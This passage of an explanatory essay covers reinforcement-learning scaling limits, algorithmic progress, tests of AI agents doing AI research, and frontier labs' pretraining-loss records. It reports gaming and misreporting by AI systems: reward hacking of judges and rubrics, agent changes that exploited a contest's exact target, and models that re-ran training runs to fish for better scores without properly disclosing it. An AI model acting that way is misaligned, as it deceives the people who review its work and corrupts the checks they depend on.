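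With this method, pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. On three of them the change was at most 0.4 points. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. Some "unsolvable" problems may also have gone unsolved only by chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

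Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved that under certain assumptions every gain in pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, makes some problem harder to solve. Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts and geometry in 40%, and that 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 30% only with geometry. The model solves 54% of problems with one attempt and 99.8% within ten. If training raises the share of algebra attempts to 95%, pass@1 rises to 68%, but the share of problems solved within ten attempts falls to 82%.

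The theorem explains how the curves can cross, but it does not settle the dispute. Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, each of which is the only way to solve some problems, so the model cannot invent a strategy or get better at one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related account, in which training can fix on a wrong approach before the model has tried a rare correct one.

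Training can also enable a model to solve new problems by making it more accurate at steps it can already perform. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. For a solution with 20 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 70% to 95% raises the success rate from about 0.08% to 36%. Practice on short problems could therefore make long ones solvable without teaching the model any new kind of step.

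Long tasks provide some of the best evidence of expansion. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that act repeatedly and see the result of each action, in programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. But when they put both models in identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in the grid game.

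The trained model's advantage came from recovering from mistakes. Starting from the same point just after an error, it finished 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed only a few turns. The base model could produce most of the individual actions, but it rarely produced a long enough sequence of good ones.

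Whether training can teach models to combine separate skills is also uncertain. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training let models go from chaining two sub-problems to chaining three to five, but only if they had already seen some two-part examples. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills they already had. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that in many cases reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already assigns enough probability to good solutions.

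By early 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Training makes existing solutions more reliable on tasks well within that limit and may produce new behaviour on tasks near it. Most of the experiments that found no expansion used standard training on short problems with a single answer. They also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems, one of which has since overturned an eighty-year-old mathematical conjecture.

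Even if Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, a base model's limits differ from a human's. A base model may already be able to solve some problems that no person has solved, though only once in many attempts. A verifier can find the successful attempts, and training can make them common.

### Where the training curves level off

Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic study of what more computation buys in reinforcement learning, using over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems kept back from the same collection. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to its average success rate *R* after an amount of computation *C*:

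*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, and *A* is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches but never passes. *C*mid is the amount of computation needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model gets half its gain at *C*mid, 90% at three times *C*mid and 99% at ten times. After that, more computation adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

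Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Its asymptote was a success rate of about 64.5%, whereas the kind of power law that researchers fit to pretraining loss would have predicted an eventual rate of 100%.

Several changes moved the asymptote:

- Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.
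- Replacing a common formula for the training update with either of two newer ones raised it by a large margin.
- Allowing attempts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final level.
- Using more problems in each training step had a similar effect.
- A much larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

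Other choices, such as how to rescale the scores, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its asymptote. Removing any one component from the finished recipe barely changed the asymptote, so several of the improvements overlap.

An asymptote is therefore specific to one model, one collection of problems and one recipe. People can raise it, as the change in numerical precision shows, and none of these changes required an explanation of how the model reasons. But computation alone did not raise it; someone had to notice that small rounding differences were spoiling the training signal, or pay for a larger model. The study also provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problems, since its test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

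OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, show roughly how much computation each gain required. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the computation it used to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At the training curve's rate of improvement, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much computation. A later chart that also covers o3 fits this rate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

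Pretraining appears to yield larger gains for the same proportional increase in computation. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that a model needs roughly a thousand times more computation when answering to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation, about the step from one early GPT generation to the next. By the ratio in OpenAI's charts, reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to do the same.

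Developers could ignore such rates while reinforcement learning was a small part of training compute. DeepSeek, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts equal to pretraining. A chart that the AI company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

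These estimates combine a few charts from 2024 and 2025, mostly about one competition, where scores cannot rise above 100%. They describe how much computation each gain took with the recipes of the time. A better recipe can change that amount, so the estimates are a reason to expect that progress from scaling alone will take a lot of computation, and a weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

### Judging results when no verifier exists

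Reinforcement learning is limited by how well people can judge the results of an ability, rather than by how well they can design it. For most work that people do, judging the results is much harder than scoring a game of Go.

Even in mathematics, a typical verifier compares only final answers, so it can reward faulty reasoning. One AIME problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. Yue and colleagues selected a Qwen model's solution by hand and printed it as an example of correct reasoning. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the final answer, 73, is right, so the verifier would give the solution full reward. A proof checker tests every step and would reject it, but most problems do not come in a form that a proof checker can process.

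Part of the measured gain can also come from better formatting. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the solution, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, which suggests that some of its failures came from not following the expected format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that formatting accounted for most of the improvement in short training runs, although longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

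Outside mathematics and programming, people often have to build the test before they can train a model on it. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, trainers build an imitation site that covers almost every step a user might take. Chetan Rane, a head of product at the company, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation to new situations, but also "fundamental limitations". Scale AI benefits if every task needs its own environment, because it sells this work, but *OMEGA* also found little transfer to problems that need a new strategy.

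Where no such test is possible, developers can train a judge. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the preferred answer usually scores higher. In the standard version, the model estimates the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* as

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

The judge's score then replaces the verifier. The judge can rate millions of attempts that nobody has time to read, but it was trained on people's comparisons. If the raters can't tell a sound legal argument from one that is merely confident, their comparisons don't train the judge to distinguish them.

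Reinforcement learning makes a judge's mistakes more serious because it searches for whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Suppose a judge approves every good answer and also 1% of bad ones. On a task where half of all attempts are good, 99% of the approved attempts are good. On a harder task where one attempt in a thousand is good, only 9% of the approved attempts are. Training would then mostly reinforce bad attempts that the judge approved, making them more common in the next round.

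In this example, the judge is equally accurate on both tasks, which differ only in difficulty. A judge that works well for ordinary tasks may therefore fail on the tasks where a system might surpass people. Adding judges helps less than it might, because language models tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so they may all miss the same flaw.

Rubrics make a judge's task more specific. They are easier to inspect than a single score, and a model can apply them to many attempts. But reinforcement learning trains the learner to satisfy each line of the rubric as it is graded. A rubric for legal work might give points for citing a relevant precedent. If the grader doesn't look up the case, an invented precedent gets as many points as a real one and is easier to produce. People can add a check, but only after someone notices the problem.

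Some tasks without a quick verifier eventually produce a clear result, such as whether a drug works in a trial or whether a forecast turns out right. But scoring each attempt may take years or cost millions of dollars, and reinforcement learning may need thousands of scored attempts. A simulation can replace the trial, but then training rewards drugs that work in the simulation, including any that work only because the simulation is wrong.

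## Studies of where improvements in training methods came from

Developers of language models have always combined increases in training computation with changes to the network design, training procedure and data. As a result, they can now match an old model with far less computation than it originally required. The size of this algorithmic progress indicates how much of the improvement came from better methods, and the history of each method shows how much its inventors had to understand.

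### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress as a residual because they cannot observe it directly. They work out how much improvement the extra computation explains and credit the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way.

Anson Ho and colleagues applied this approach to hundreds of language models in 2024. They estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The computation developers used grew about ten-million-fold, or seven factors of ten, compared with a little over four from better methods.

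Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number *C*, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that it depends on training computation *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation brings, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, they found that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Developers can therefore reach the same capability each year with ln *F* lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since *e*^1.77 is about 6, the computation needed falls to about a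 sixth each year.

The leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year in total, so by this estimate better methods supplied slightly more than half of the improvement. But this estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave values of *k* between 0.12 and 0.20, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

One reason for the uncertainty is that computation and methods improved together. The models with the best methods usually also had the most computation, so researchers cannot tell from their scores alone which of the two helped. The residual also includes anything else that changed, especially the training data. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. The formula also keeps *k* constant, so it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion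 of computation in small and large training runs, and this assumption turned out to matter a great deal.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the historical 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual improvements saved less than half of the computation. The improvements also overlapped, so a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

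The researchers then looked for improvements that save more computation as training runs grow. They compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads tokens one after another and carries a running memory of what came before. The models they trained had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold difference. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017, by contrast, gained from extra computation almost as fast as a modern one.

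The other large change was Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, assuming that developers followed Kaplan before the correction and Hoffmann afterwards. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the extrapolated gain from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

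The logarithm is necessary because gains in efficiency multiply instead of adding. The reported total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 10^3.53. The two changes account for about 88% of that exponent, or 3.12, which corresponds to a gain of about 1,309-fold. The remaining 12% is about 0.41, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.6-fold. The smaller improvements therefore still cut the compute needed for training by more than half.

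These figures are rough because the training runs of 2023 used at least ten thousand times as much computation as the largest run in the experiments. When the researchers varied the difference between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another way of varying it gave an even wider range. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. People have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The study leaves out progress after 2023, including most of the progress in reinforcement learning.

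If most of the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models that all use the same recent design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Since the design never changes, the 63% comes entirely from scaling.

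The transformer was valuable mainly because it made additional computation more useful, as Sutton would have expected. But developers who had kept scaling LSTMs would have fallen far behind. Computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold disadvantage equals roughly four years of growth. Someone had to find the better design, but they could do so without explaining how trained transformers work.

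### The knowledge behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and grouped them by technical purpose. Sorting them by the knowledge they required takes some judgement, but most fall under engineering or trial and error.

Thirteen of the 36 innovations are pure engineering, because they do mathematically the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the arithmetic of attention so a chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. ZeRO divides the data needed for training among many chips instead of giving each chip a full copy. Inventing these methods took expert knowledge of hardware but no knowledge of why networks learn. Three more innovations let chips work with shorter,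 less precise numbers.

Other improvements came from trial and error. The clearest example is SwiGLU, the unexplained formula in Llama. Developers also found that ending training with especially good text improves models, and that changing one constant in how a model encodes word positions helps it handle longer documents. The catalogue's two scaling laws also belong in this group, since researchers obtained them by training many models and fitting curves to the results.

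A few innovations did begin with theoretical reasoning about optimisation, the representation of word order or the choice of training task. AdamW separates weight decay from the gradient update because the standard method applied weight decay unevenly across parameters. Rotary position embedding comes from a mathematical requirement that attention between two tokens should depend on how far apart they are. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, is based on an idea about what a harder prediction task would teach.

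The transformer is harder to classify. Its designers wanted chips to process all the tokens in a passage at once, which an LSTM cannot do. They also guessed that attention would be enough without the LSTM's running memory, and experiments showed that it was.

None of the 36 innovations rested on an account of how people reason or what makes a system intelligent. This is good evidence against the premise that designers must understand an ability before they can build it. However, the catalogue covers only successful pretraining methods that two companies disclosed. It goes back only to 2014, so it leaves out the basic idea of a neural network, which researchers borrowed from the brain decades earlier. The inventors' hunches may also have come partly from ideas about thinking that they left out of their papers.

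Barnett was mainly interested in how much computation the inventors had used. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a millionth of what Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Hoffmann's scaling experiments took over 2,000 times as many operations as the transformer experiments. Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips.

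Barnett concluded that limits on computation alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. The two findings are compatible, because a method can take little computation to invent and still need large training runs to be of much use. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers he examined, leaving out earlier failures and later, larger tests. The computation used to develop new methods also rose about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount.

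Leading companies now spend heavily on the search for better training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. Computation therefore partly replaces insight even in this search, but it cannot do so completely, because someone still has to decide what to try.

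### Tests of AI as a source of research ideas

If scaling stalls, progress will depend more on new ideas, and AI systems might supply some of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether they could in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

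METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge's estimates to put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

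Six AI models then worked alone for up to five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on chips and on running the model itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress: their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The best two did better:

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
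| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |

These gains are comparable to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. It also studied how long each training step took and found a faster way to load data, which the maintainer liked. Some other changes exploited the contest's exact target and would not have helped in other training runs.

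The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% speed-up costs people only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. Wasteful experiments made up most of the cost in most runs, but METR doubted that the agents would have made much more progress without them.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, explains why a larger budget might not help. Agents quickly find the improvements within their reach, like pickers taking the low fruit, and gain little from more time. Some human contributions to the speedrun were much deeper. Muon, a new way of calculating parameter updates, came out of original mathematical work and cut the training time by 21% in one step. Developers have since adopted it widely.

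The speedrun is close to a best case for automated research, because a training run takes under two minutes and gives a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose a paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen, cut off their internet access, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours.

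Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement but slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied its method from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

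Two newer models had probably learned about the human technique in training but still failed to match it, so they had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out. However, the test has only one target, which Epoch AI chose because its inventors had succeeded. Many human researchers given the same task and budget would probably also have failed.

Most research questions don't come with a score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues that tests with easily checked answers are weak evidence of how well agents can do such research. In its study, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

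Agents worked alone in all these tests, so the results may underestimate what people and AI can do together. The results also go out of date quickly, since developers have released stronger models since the summer. The failures are still relevant to the ceiling argument, because the misleading write-ups made more work for the people checking them. If agents produced thousands of research results a day, progress could depend on how quickly people or reliable tests could find the few that were real.

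### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to AI as a research tool. METR staff examined the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and interviewed employees. They published their assessment on 5 November.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

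METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic improved its models twice as fast as before with AI's help, and would have improved them about 1.2 times as fast without it. Employees mostly used the models as assistants. They estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence, and speeding up individual tasks does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

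Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration and concluded that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

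The assessment is stronger evidence that AI can speed up research than that it can replace scaling. Anthropic's computation did not need to grow faster for progress to accelerate, but it did keep growing. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would become major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. It also noted that the index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. OpenAI has also said that AI helped design its models, but this does not show what would happen if computation stopped growing.

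### Progress without more computation

Cunningham and colleagues modelled the conditions under which AI research could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in training computation or the number of human researchers. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each new idea may be harder to find than the last, as Thorstad objects. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second.

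The team estimated the threshold from historical data. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. That efficiency gain raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

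For comparison, Anthropic employees had reported a fourfold increase in their productivity while Claude gained 16 points on the index, or about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Below the threshold, AI would still contribute ideas, but progress would gradually slow once computation stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their estimates are rough and that the benefit per point has been rising. They also published in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

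This calculation treats better algorithms and more computation as interchangeable, so that capability *C* depends only on the quality of the algorithms *A* multiplied by training computation *T*. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also describe an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose *T* stays at 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If *T* then increases to 20, capability rises to 400 because developers can use some of the better algorithms. Even if AI became excellent at inventing algorithms, progress under these conditions would stop until someone supplied more chips.

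Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this outcome. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computation every year. They had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget, and might find some if their computation stopped growing. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

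The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this reply. Its rules fix the hardware, yet contributors who started from a transformer made training more than 20 times as fast within two years. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than tenfold from improvements to the transformer. The comparison is imperfect because speedrun contributors also saved time by using faster code and tuning their methods to a single target. They were also training a small model to a level that OpenAI had reached in 2019, so their success does not show that a fixed budget would be enough to improve the most capable models.

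## Records from frontier laboratories, 2022 to 2026

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and until late 2026 they rarely published measurements of them. On 22 November, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the original ChatGPT. Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. The companies were debating whether developers should agree on a limit to pretraining loss to slow AI progress, but their figures also bear on how much of that progress came from scaling.

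### Abilities that appeared as loss fell

OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described what the models could do at several levels of loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could make good use of reasoning that it wrote out step by step. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

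Branwen had expected small reductions in loss to bring large gains in ability, without knowing which abilities they would be. OpenAI didn't know either, and Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. OpenAI's researchers worked to lower the loss and found out afterwards what the resulting model could do. They noticed that GPT-4 was good at written-out reasoning, for example, and then trained later models to do it better. This is strong evidence against the premise that designers must understand an ability before they can build it.

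Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to the strong scaling claim applies here too, since a forecast that names no ability is hard to refute. Pachocki's forecast is easier to test than most because it gives a range of loss. If a model reached 0.69 without gaining any important ability that earlier models lacked, he would have been wrong, although people might disagree about what counts as important.

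He also lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies use different test data and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining, especially written-out reasoning, which greatly increases a model's ability without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that a perfect predictor of this code would have. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger gain in ability.

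### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with about one year at the later rate.

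The earlier line averages over an uneven period that ended in a long plateau before the acceleration in 2026. Much of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876.

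More computation could explain part of the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76. In the scaling experiments of 2020, each doubling of computation lowered the loss by about 3.4%. At that rate, the fall would take about 30 times as much computation, or two and a half years of growth at the usual fourfold a year. Ordinary growth would not produce that within a year, but a company that had put off larger training runs could catch up quickly. This estimate is rough because the experiments used much smaller models and a different kind of text.

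Some evidence suggests that OpenAI caught up in this way. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its spare computation in a few large steps. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

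OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. AI assistance may therefore matter more for what happens next than for how the acceleration began. OpenAI knows its training runs best, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check its attribution.

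The acceleration might also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern that Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code. A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also have affected the measurements. OpenAI made this change with GPT-4o in 2024. If a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of about 0.95 per token. The change could therefore have hidden some earlier progress, which would make the sevenfold ratio too high, but it cannot have caused a break in 2026.

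Results from other companies make it unlikely that the whole acceleration is an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones with losses well below 0.9.

Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also fell faster over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures from the company's charts. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Over the next 14 months it fell by about 0.025 a year, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. It then fell by about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

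By this calculation, Anthropic's recent rate is a little more than twice its early rate, and the change was more gradual than OpenAI's. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one may also exaggerate the most recent rate. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the companies use different data and units. Both records show that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but Anthropic's does not support the sevenfold figure.

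### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

According to 机器之心, METR found no change in the Epoch Capabilities Index to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss. Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), helps to explain why. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling experiments, calls loss an excellent research tool but emphasises that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

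He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

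Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These scores are from Anthropic's index, but its scores for o1 and o3 are close to the 142.7 and 147.1 that Epoch AI gives them on the public version.

The table also contains evidence for scaling pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's lower loss to its larger size. The bigger pretraining run brought less than half the gain that reinforcement learning brought between GPT-4o and o3. However, this comparison does not account for cost, and developers can combine the two methods by applying reinforcement learning to a larger model.

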